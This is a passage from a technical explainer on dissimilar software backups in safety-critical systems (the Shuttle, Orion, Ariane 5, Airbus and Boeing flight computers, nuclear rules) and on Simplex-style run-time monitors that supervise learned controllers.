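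The earlier example shows how different the two methods must be. Suppose each method still has trouble with 1 percent of inputs, but not necessarily the same 1 percent. If half of the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, the two versions fail together on 50 inputs in a million instead of 100. The rate falls to the independent estimate of one in a million only when the overlap falls to 1 percent. With any less overlap, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

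Bishop reports one experiment in which such negative dependence occurred. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program, and researchers later measured how often pairs of faults in early versions caused failures together. Some pairs caused failures together much less often than chance would predict. In these pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never cause errors on the same input. Other pairs caused failures together far more often than chance would predict, mostly because of the requirements.

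The teams did not plan these opposite faults, and it is hard to choose a method that will produce them. In the 2026 experiment, changing the programming language had little effect on which inputs were difficult, because the difficulty came from the geometry. Bishop also found little connection between the choice of language and the faults that programs shared.

A difference in design helps most when it changes how the program handles the difficult part of the job. The Shuttle's two programs scheduled their tasks differently, so a timing problem in one was unlikely to occur in the other. But they used the same basic guidance laws for ascent, so separate coding did not protect against a mistake in those laws. The programs could also agree and both be wrong, as the team found in one test.

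### Pairing a complex program with a very simple one

Engineers can rarely measure the covariance for two real programs because reliable programs fail too seldom. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to avoid measuring it when one program is simple enough to have no faults.

One approach to building a backup pairs two different parts, called *channels*. Channel A is complex, so engineers accept that it will sometimes fail. Channel B does only the essential safety job, and is simple enough that engineers may be able to check it completely. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software and the secondary one is much simpler and does not depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor. The Simplex architecture for supervising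 an unverified controller also pairs a complex part with a simple one.

Littlewood and Rushby call channel B "perfect" if it will never fail in its safety job, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that it is, so they use *p*<sub>B</sub> for the probability that it is not. This differs from a failure rate, because a channel with one fault is imperfect even if the fault rarely matters. For channel A, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the ordinary probability that it fails when the system needs to act. They then argue as follows:

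1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and channel B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect channel B fails every time channel A does.
3. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which situation arises. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A will fail this time.

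The chance of system failure is therefore at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. If A fails in one emergency out of 1,000, and B has a one in 100 chance of containing a fault, the system will fail in at most one emergency out of 100,000.

Multiplying is safe here, unlike with two complex programs, because the second step already assumes that if B has a fault, it fails whenever the other channel does. A faulty B would probably fail less often than that.

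The argument treats the two probabilities as known, but in practice safety assessors must estimate them, and one piece of evidence can affect both estimates. If tests show that A's designers misunderstood a requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for any cause that could affect both channels, and assume that the system is certain to fail if one exists:

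P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. With the figures above, the total is about two failures in 100,000 emergencies. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect to a hundredth would reduce the total only to about one in 100,000, because *C* would stay the same. Once the simple channel is good enough, further checking of its code achieves little unless engineers also reduce the shared causes of failure, such as common sensors and misunderstood requirements.

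Assessors estimate *p*<sub>B</sub> by judgement, using evidence such as mathematical proofs about the program and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience of making such estimates. If the final assessment revealed even one fault, engineers could no longer claim the channel was perfect and would have to replace it.

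At almost 100,000 words of code, the Shuttle's backup software for orbital flight would have been a poor candidate for such a claim. The 12,000-word version for the landing tests was much closer to the kind of channel that Littlewood and Rushby describe.

### When the simple channel acts needlessly

A second channel can intervene when nothing is wrong. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive, but taking control from a working autopilot may be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this risk for a system in which a complex channel does all the normal work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it detects unsafe behaviour.

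The complex channel can't prevent false alarms, because only the monitor triggers alarms. Apart from causes that both parts share, the rate of false alarms is at most the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause them, multiplied by how often that fault would do so. For example, if the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a fault, and the fault would cause a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the average rate is one false alarm per million hours. Where a false alarm could be disastrous, the monitor must meet a very strict standard even if the complex channel almost never fails.

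A monitor can also be free of programming errors and still act at the wrong time. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled, and as its pilots struggled to recover, it rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data from one of the aircraft's data buses, so it triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The software worked as specified, but the specification was based on the assumption that no real roll could be that fast.

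Making a monitor less sensitive has its own risks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest instead monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

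## Who builds dissimilar backups today, and what do safety rules ask for?

NASA still builds dissimilar backups for crewed spacecraft. Its Orion capsule, which took four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in April 2026, has a separately written backup program on a different kind of computer. Airbus also varies the design and software of its flight control computers, while Boeing used different processors in the 777 but ran the same program on all of them. Regulators seldom require a second program. They usually accept other evidence instead, such as a stricter development process or proof that there is time to restart the computers.

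### Orion's backup

Orion has four primary flight computer modules, which all run the same software of more than 750,000 lines. Each module constantly checks its own calculations. Logan Kugler, quoted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), explains that each contains a pair of processors that check each other. If a module finds a mismatch, it stops transmitting so that it can't send a corrupted command. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, it then resets itself, gets the spacecraft's current state from the other modules and rejoins them within 22 seconds. Orion takes its commands from the highest-priority module still transmitting, rather than from a vote among the modules.

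This scheme works well against radiation, which may upset one processor in a pair but not the other. It offers no protection against a shared software fault. NASA and Lockheed Martin, Orion's main contractor, developed the backup for faults that affect all four modules. *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* (Hirsh and Gupta, 2023) describes the backup as more dissimilar than the Shuttle's, with different hardware, a different operating system and different developers. The talk's abstract adds that the primary and backup software use different compilers and share no libraries.

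The backup is much smaller than the primary software and leaves more decisions to people. Hirsh and Gupta give its size as about 20,000 lines in one place. In another, they give just under 40,000 hand-written lines plus more than 40,000 that a tool generates from a database. The larger total, roughly 80,000 lines, is about a tenth the size of the primary software. The backup's main job is to keep the crew alive for about three hours while the primary system recovers, but it can also complete a re-entry or an engine burn on its own.

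All of Orion's sensor data passes through eight power and data units, which also operate its valves and thrusters. The backup therefore probably depends on the same units as the primary computers, so a fault in those units could affect both.

| Feature | Shuttle backup | Orion backup |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Same model as the primaries | Different type |
| Operating system | Different | Different |
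| Size compared with the primary software | About a quarter | About a tenth at most |
| Phases covered | Ascent, entry and some emergency returns | Entry only on Artemis I; ascent, orbit and entry from Artemis II |
| Sensor data before takeover | Obtained by listening to replies to PASS's requests | Probably through the same units as the primaries |
| What triggers takeover | The crew pressed a button | The primaries stop sending commands |
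| Return to the primary system | Only in orbit or on the ground | Planned within about three hours |

The most important difference between Orion's backup and the Shuttle's is how they take over. Orion's backup sends commands constantly, but the spacecraft ignores them while any primary module is active. If all four primary modules stop, the backup's commands take effect immediately. The Shuttle's crew had to engage their backup themselves, which took ten seconds in the 1981 simulation.

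A Shuttle crew could also engage the backup when PASS was still running but flying the vehicle badly. Orion's automatic rule, however, leaves the four primary modules in control even if they all keep sending wrong commands. The crew can switch to manual flying at any time, but their hand controls feed into the same primary guidance software, so manual flying would not help against every fault in that software. Under the rule that Hirsh and Gupta describe, somebody would have to stop the primary modules from transmitting before the backup could take over.

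Software commonly fails by giving wrong commands while it keeps running. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) covers 55 serious software incidents, mostly in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85 percent of them and stopped or produced no output in the other 15 percent. These figures suggest that waiting for the primary computers to stop producing output is not enough. They are not the odds for Orion, because the collection includes only incidents with serious consequences or narrow escapes, and would leave out a computer that stopped and restarted harmlessly.

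Orion's backup flew on Artemis I, the uncrewed flight of 2022. It ran and issued commands during the last few hours of the mission, but the primary computers worked normally and kept control, so the flight did not test the backup against a real failure. Hirsh and Gupta's lessons from the project mostly concern the effort of maintaining a second program. People who changed or fixed the primary software could forget about the backup. Tests also needed real hardware or recorded data, because the documents describing the equipment did not always match it.

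### Ariane 5's identical standby

Hirsh and Gupta mention the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket beside their explanation of the Orion backup. That rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran as a standby, with identical hardware and software. On 4 June 1996, both units shut down within about a twentieth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up seconds later. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, gives this sequence:

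1. The units used software from the earlier Ariane 4, including a function that aligned them before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 crew on the ground could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. One of the function's values therefore became too large when the software tried to convert it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767.
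3. The standby unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The active unit then did the same.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which mistook it for flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But there is no evidence that anyone checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

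Lions attributes the decision to shut down the processor to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching a unit off and using the spare makes sense when a part has broken, but on this flight the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

A second unit with separately written software might have saved the rocket, since another team might have protected the conversion. But both teams would have worked from a specification that left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any such error. The inquiry board mostly recommended simpler remedies: turning off the alignment function at lift-off, testing the units with the real trajectory, and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. It also recommended that backup plans account for software failures.

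The accident also illustrates a difficulty with NASA's 85 percent figure, because whether a failure counts as silence or wrong output can depend on which part of the system the analyst looks at. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists Ariane 5 under wrong output, although the units' processors had stopped. It lists the Shuttle's launch delay of April 1981 under silence, although PASS was still running.

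### How Airbus and Boeing varied their computers

On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilots' controls and move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two different types of flight control computer. Later Airbus models have primary computers (PRIMs) and secondary computers (SECs). *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the company's engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains how the designs differ.

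Each computer has a command channel, which calculates orders for the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks them. The two channels have separate processors, memories and power supplies. They have basically the same hardware design but run different software. If the two channels' results differ significantly, the computer cuts its own connection to the controls and another computer takes over.

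The PRIMs and SECs differ more widely. On the A380, they use different processors, and Airbus generates much of their code with different tools. Their functional specifications also differ. The PRIM runs the more elaborate functions, including protections that keep the aircraft within safe flight limits. The SEC has fewer functions and less demanding standards for passenger comfort, and Traverse and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes it more robust. The Shuttle's two programs, by contrast, had largely the same requirements.

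This variety costs less because an airliner needs several computers anyway. On the A340-600, any one of four computers can control pitch. Control passes from the first primary computer (PRIM) to the second, and then to the secondary computers (SECs). Three computers would be enough to meet the safety targets, and the fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one out of order.

Traverse and colleagues report that using different types of computer has proved useful in service. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the electronics overheated, and both computers of one type stopped. Engineers traced the problem to a component in one batch of those computers. Identical computers could share this physical weakness, so the benefit came from different hardware rather than different software.

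An A330 with this family of flight controls lost all three primary computers in Taipei in 2020. A simpler secondary system can keep an aircraft controllable without restoring every lost function, such as the automatic brakes in that case.

Airbus also found that separate teams do not always make different choices. Fewer suppliers now make electronic components, so two teams working independently are likely to pick some of the same parts. Airbus therefore has its PRIM and SEC teams agree in advance to use different components, which makes the two designs less alike than complete isolation would have.

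Boeing took another approach with the 777, which entered service in 1995. Each of its three primary flight computers has three channels, one with an AMD processor, one with an Intel processor and one with a Motorola processor. The processors need different compilers, but all nine channels run a program built from the same source code, written in Ada. If one type of processor or compiler has a design fault, the other two channels in each computer can outvote it, but a mistake in the source code can affect all nine. The pilots can also bypass the primary computers with a simpler direct mode, in which separate electronics pass their commands to the control surfaces.

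A single program is cheaper to write and check than three, and Boeing's arrangement protects against hidden faults in very complicated chips. But Prokop's collection of 55 incidents suggests that missing code is a greater danger than faulty software tools. Forty percent of the incidents involved missing code, often because nobody had anticipated a situation, and none resulted from a programming language, compiler, development tool or operating system. Airbus's different specifications offer some protection against such omissions, while different compilers offer none. The collection doesn't measure how often processor design faults occur, so it can't show whether Boeing's choice of hardware was worthwhile.

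### NASA's requirements for crewed spacecraft

A spacecraft that carries people must be able to survive at least one failure that could otherwise be catastrophic. Under HR-31, NASA leaves the choice between similar and dissimilar redundancy to the project's design and safety analysis. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) lists a related NASA human-rating requirement that a spacecraft have a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves in a way that could be catastrophic.

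NASA's guidance on HR-31 gives projects three ways to deal with a software common-mode failure, in order of effectiveness:

- **Tolerate it.** This is the preferred option. A project can provide dissimilar software for the most critical functions, or let the crew operate equipment directly without the faulty software.
- **Recover in time.** If analysis shows that the crew can wait long enough, the project can rely on restarting or repairing the software. It then needs no second program. A backup can also serve this purpose if it has separate requirements and shares no code with the primary.
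- **Accept the risk.** A project can ask for formal approval to do this for a specific hazard if tolerating the failure would be unreasonable or there is no time to recover. It has to support the request with evidence such as strict coding standards, code audits and extra testing. NASA does not grant blanket approvals.

Whether a spacecraft needs a dissimilar backup depends heavily on how much time it has to recover from a software failure. During a launch, re-entry or engine burn, the primary software may take too long to restart, which is why Orion's backup runs continuously in those phases. During a quiet part of a mission, a restart may be enough. But in its 2023 bulletin, NASA warns against relying on restarts, because they would have cleared only about 2 percent of the failures in which software produced wrong output.

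NASA's more recent guidance on electronics also does not require a particular design. In *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) ask designers to describe how dissimilar their redundant parts are and to list everything that could make several fail together, including shared software and compilers. How much of this risk is acceptable depends on the programme's risk tolerance. The guidance deals mainly with physical faults, but its advice on detecting failures also matters for software backups.

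Hodson and colleagues calculate the reliability of a system with a primary computer and one backup in two ways. The first calculation assumes that the backup takes over after every primary failure, and the second allows for failures that the backup does not detect. The first predicts 62 percent higher reliability over a year than the second. Engineers typically assume that self-tests and watchdog timers, which trip when a computer stops responding, detect fewer than half of failures. A project that assumes every failure will be detected can therefore greatly overestimate the value of a good backup.

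When a project builds a backup, NASA's 2023 bulletin recommends making it simpler than the primary software and dissimilar to it, especially in its requirements and testing. Prokop emphasizes these two areas because a large share of incidents involved missing code, which tests based on the same incomplete requirements are unlikely to reveal.

The argument against a backup is that it adds complexity and uses resources that could improve the primary system. In its guidance, NASA asks designers to weigh these drawbacks and acknowledges that the type of redundancy is often controversial. Garman had made a similar complaint about the Shuttle's backup.

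### Guidance for civil aircraft

US and European rules require that any combination of failures that would be catastrophic for an airliner be extremely improbable, which engineers interpret as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. To prevent design mistakes, the authorities rely mainly on a strict development process, with separate guidelines for aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware. In 2006, Traverse and colleagues found no clear requirement that a design tolerate its own faults, unless the manufacturer wanted to reduce its development effort. Airbus follows the strictest process and also uses different kinds of computers to protect against mistakes that the process misses.

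The main software guideline, DO-178C, takes a similar position in a passage that Prokop's 2022 presentation reproduces. Developers usually can't measure how much protection dissimilar programs provide, so they normally add them only after completing the full verification that a single program would need. They may verify each version less thoroughly if the safety assessment shows that the resulting risk of losing the function is acceptable.

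An airliner's developer can therefore use dissimilar software in place of some of the evidence normally required, whereas NASA lets a project offer other evidence instead of using dissimilar software. The experiments with separately written programs are a reason to be cautious about reducing verification.

DO-178C also warns that errors made before the versions split can remain in both. A system that compares the two versions may also disconnect when their results differ too much, and the aircraft then loses a function it needs. A manufacturer has to pay for the second version and manage these risks without being able to calculate the benefit.

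### Nuclear protection systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to demanding dissimilarity, which the nuclear industry calls diversity. Under a policy dating from 1993, a company that wants to install a digital reactor protection system must analyse what would happen if a common software fault disabled it during an accident. If the plant would lose a safety function, it must have a diverse way to perform either that function or a different function that gives adequate protection. The diverse equipment must be unlikely to fail from the same cause, but it need not meet the same safety grade as the main system if its quality is good enough.

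A company can avoid this obligation by showing that it has dealt with the possibility of a common fault. According to NEI (2021), draft guidance from the US nuclear industry's trade association, the NRC's staff position at the time offered three ways to do this. The company could build enough diversity into the digital system itself, test the system so thoroughly that a hidden fault was no longer a concern, or use other protective measures that the NRC accepted. Testing that thorough is realistic only for simple devices.

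The industry has long wanted more freedom to use such measures. In *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure*, a report for the Electric Power Research Institute, Nguyen and Torok (2010) called the problem an unsettled technical and regulatory issue for new plants and digital upgrades, and proposed combining diversity with defensive design measures. A second protection system costs money to build, test and maintain, and it can shut down a healthy reactor by mistake. If requiring one makes a digital upgrade too expensive, a plant may keep ageing equipment longer.

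In 2023, the NRC's commissioners broadened the policy to let companies use risk assessments to argue that a shared software fault would add too little danger to justify a diverse system, or that other measures would control it well enough. Such an argument needs a credible estimate of the fault's likelihood and effects, and the likelihood of a software fault is very hard to estimate.

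## How is an independent backup placed beside a learned controller?

Engineers who let a neural network steer a machine usually supervise it while it runs, because they cannot prove beforehand that it will always behave safely. Mathematical methods for verifying neural networks exist, but Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, consider them impractical for complex spacecraft control because they handle only small state spaces and short periods. In *run-time assurance*, a supervisor checks the network during operation and overrides it when necessary, so engineers need to verify the supervisor more thoroughly than the network.

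The supervised controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, whatever the cause, so the same method could supervise a neural network.

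### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for run-time assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha (2001) describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- The *high-performance controller* does the normal work but is too complex to verify. In this case, it is the learned controller.
- The *simple controller* does only what safety requires, and engineers can verify it. It is the fallback controller.
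- The *switching logic* decides which of them controls the machine. It contains the monitor.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, remove or change any items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system always sorts correctly, however many mistakes the fast program contains.

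There may be no quick test of whether a steering command is the best one, so Simplex checks instead whether the simple controller could still recover the machine after the command. It rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts the rest. The learned controller can therefore drive slowly or wastefully without triggering a takeover.

Sha's 2001 paper also questions the common belief that diversity by itself makes software robust. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, expresses the argument as a formula. The chance that a program runs for time *t* without failing is

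*R* = e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. A team that writes three versions on a fixed budget can spend only a third of the effort on each. For a program that would fail once in ten years on average if it received the whole budget, the formula gives these results:

| How the team spends the budget | Chance of failure in the first year |
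|---|---|
| One full program | 10% |
| Three full programs with a majority vote | 17% |
| One full program and a backup a tenth as complex, with half the effort each | 0.4% |

The last two figures assume that the programs fail independently, which the experiments with separately written versions contradict. The last one also assumes that the switch always works. The formula was postulated rather than measured, so 0.4 percent is not a realistic prediction. But the calculation shows why a team with money for a second program may do better to keep it simple than to duplicate every function of the first.

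### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe. A state includes whatever affects the machine's next movements, such as its position, speed and direction. A machine can be outside the recoverable set before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can stop in time.

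The monitor checks the machine at regular intervals. It accepts a command only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is inside the recoverable set. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback. If *x* is the current state, *u* the proposed command, *T* the time until the next check and *S* the recoverable set, the monitor accepts the command only if

Reach(*x*, *u*, *T*) ⊆ *S*

This rule keeps the machine safe for the following reasons:

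1. The machine starts inside the recoverable set.
2. If the monitor accepts a command, the machine will still be inside the set at the next check.
3. If the monitor rejects a command, the machine is still inside the set, because the previous check ensured it. The fallback can therefore take over safely.

None of these steps depends on how the learned controller chose its command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because developers can change the controller without verifying the supervisor again. But the steps do assume that the monitor has accurate data on the machine's state, predicts its movement correctly and finishes each check on time. An early Simplex system for balancing a pendulum could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor, according to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation supervised by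 Sha.

### When must the monitor take over?

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s², but only after a delay of 0.3 seconds while the computer responds and the brakes engage. The distance it needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres

At this speed, the car is in the recoverable set only if the obstacle is at least 39.3 metres away, so the monitor must act before the obstacle is that close.

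The monitor also has to allow for how far and how fast the car could travel before the next check. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². By the next check, the car would travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would need another 40.4 metres to stop. The monitor must reject this command if the obstacle is less than about 42.4 metres away. It could still accept a command to brake at that distance.

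The calculation also depends on how well the car can brake. On a wet road it might manage only 4 m/s² and would then need 56 metres. The table shows what happens if the monitor assumes each braking rate, leaving out the interval between checks.

| Braking rate the monitor assumes | Distance at takeover | Result on a dry road (6 m/s²) | Result on a wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 39.3 m | Stops just in time | Hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s |
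| 4 m/s² | 56 m | Stops about 17 m short | Stops just in time |

The narrower margin makes the monitor take over late on a wet road, while the wider one can cause needless takeovers on a dry road. For example, to stop two metres behind a queue of traffic, a learned controller that brakes gently at 4 m/s² would start braking 52 metres from the queue. With the wider margin, the monitor would already have taken over and braked hard, perhaps with another car close behind.

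A monitor that measures the road's grip can use the narrower margin on dry roads and the wider one on wet roads, but a wrong measurement could cause a late takeover. No margin helps if a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead, because the car is then outside the recoverable set before either controller can respond.

Crenshaw recommends writing the margin into the requirements. In one example, the simple controller must keep a model car at least 0.5 metres from a wall, while the complex controller may drive only if the car stays at least 0.75 metres away. Crenshaw also sets a limit on the error in the estimated position, because the margin is of little use if the error can exceed it.

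### A test on a delivery robot

A robot experiment shows how hard it is to set this margin in practice. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot intended for urban parcel delivery (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path. Its learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. The fallback steered towards a point a short distance ahead on the path and had two versions, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovered sooner.

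The team calculated the recoverable sets in advance. They divided the robot's possible positions and headings relative to the path into small cells, and accepted a cell only if they could prove that the fallback would return the robot to the path without breaking the one-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While the robot drove, the monitor predicted where the next command would take it and checked whether the predicted state was in an accepted cell. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle.

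The team first simulated the robot with the equations from the proof. They injected a fault that reversed the steering, and the monitor looked only one control cycle ahead. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

The physical robot needed a much longer look-ahead. The team drove it around circles of three sizes, using each fallback alone and then both together, and injected faults at random. Adding up the published results for each look-ahead gives these totals:

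| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof was correct for the equations, but they left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. As a result, the monitor accepted commands that took the real robot outside its recoverable set. A longer look-ahead compensated for these omissions, but the team chose its length by experiment, so the system's safety depended on testing as well as proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest including the missing effects in future proofs.

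The team then let the neural network drive an urban test course three times, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The fallback took over about once per run, for little more than a second at most, not counting takeovers at the start and end of the course, which the team attributed to breaks in the path data. The monitor thus rarely interrupted a network that was driving fairly well, but the fault tests are better evidence of whether it could stop bad driving.

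The monitor also had to estimate how sharply the path was bending, which involved a similar compromise. Averaging over many points reduced the effect of noise but could hide a sharp bend and delay a takeover, while using fewer points revealed bends sooner but caused more false alarms. Even with the longer average, a sudden change in the planned path once triggered a needless takeover that lasted one control cycle.

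### Shields, barrier functions and detectors

Developers commonly use three techniques to build a primary safety layer.

A *shield* blocks forbidden actions, so the controller must choose from the rest. This works best when the machine has a short list of possible actions. For example, a shield could remove "change to the left lane" from the list whenever another car is in that lane. Developers can also use a shield during training to keep a network that learns by trial and error from carrying out dangerous actions.

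A *control barrier function* lets a safety layer adjust a command instead of blocking it. The function *B*(*x*) gives each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. The layer keeps *B* from falling below zero by limiting how fast it can fall. In the notation of Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, the command *u* must satisfy

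∇*B*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*B*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *B* changes, where *f* describes how the machine would move without a command and *g* describes the effect of the command. The function *α* is zero when *B* is zero and rises as *B* rises, so *B* may fall quickly when the machine is far from danger but cannot fall at the boundary. If the controller's command breaks this condition, the layer substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

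Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least one metre from a shelf, and its computer can set its speed *v* directly. If *d* is the distance to the shelf, *B* can be *d* − 1. As the robot approaches, *B* falls at the rate *v*. With the simplest choice of *α*, *α*(*B*) = *B*, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 1, with speeds in metres per second. The robot may travel at up to 3 m/s when it is four metres away, and at up to 1 m/s at two metres. If the network commands 1.5 m/s, the layer does not change the command until the robot is 2.5 metres from the shelf, then gradually slows the robot. A car cannot change speed instantly, so its barrier function would also have to account for its stopping distance.

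Barrier functions interfere less than a switch to a fallback, but Jäger and colleagues list several difficulties. A valid function is hard to find for a complicated machine with limited motors or brakes. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery. Sometimes no available command satisfies every condition, or the computer cannot find one in time.

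Developers sometimes train a second neural network as the barrier function, often alongside the controller. The layer then needs verification too. Henzinger and colleagues check only the region the machine could soon enter, rather than every possible state. At 100 points per dimension, a full check of a six-dimensional state space needs 100⁶ points, or a trillion, while a single path through that space needs only about 100. Their monitor works without access to the controller but requires a reliable bound on how far the machine could move.

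Such a check takes time, so the monitor has to look further ahead than the time the fail-safe response takes. If it observes the machine every 0.1 seconds and the response takes 0.5 seconds, Henzinger and colleagues' method checks 0.7 seconds ahead. Each check must finish before the next observation.

The third technique is a *detector of unfamiliar inputs*, which estimates whether a sensor reading or camera image differs from the training data. Some detectors examine the network's internal activity instead of its inputs. Both kinds can give a warning before the network issues a dangerous command, but an unusual input does not always lead to a bad command, and the network can also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) also warn in *GURU* that a learned model's own confidence cannot serve as an independent check, because the model can be confidently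 wrong in conditions it was not trained on.

### Where the independent backup sits

The independent backup checks each command after the primary safety layer has passed or adjusted it.

| Part | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Sensor data | Proposes a command |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Sensor data or the network's internal activity | Warns that the command may be unreliable |
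| Shield or barrier function | The proposed command and the estimated state | Blocks or adjusts the command |
| Independent monitor | The resulting command and its own estimate of the state | Accepts the command or switches to the fallback |
| Fallback controller | Its own estimate of the state | Keeps the machine safe, for example by stopping it |

Using Simplex does not by itself make a backup independent. A monitor that is written by the network's developers and uses the network's estimate of the state is still part of the primary safety layer. Conversely, a separate team could build an independent backup around a barrier function, using its own data and assumptions.

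*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models to interpret images and plan actions. A Simplex layer would supervise the learned controller during operation, and engineers would set the layer's thresholds using the failures they find in testing.

### Keeping the network from disabling the backup

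Simplex works only if a failure of the complex controller cannot stop the simple one from running. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers planned for.

Separate computers are the most direct way to isolate the backup from the neural network, but they add weight and use more power. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) instead describes running both on one chip. A small program called a *hypervisor* divides the chip's processors and memory between two isolated areas. The neural network runs in one area under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The monitor and fallback run in the other, typically under an operating system with predictable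 timing. They should keep working if the network crashes, produces its output late or is compromised by a cyberattack.

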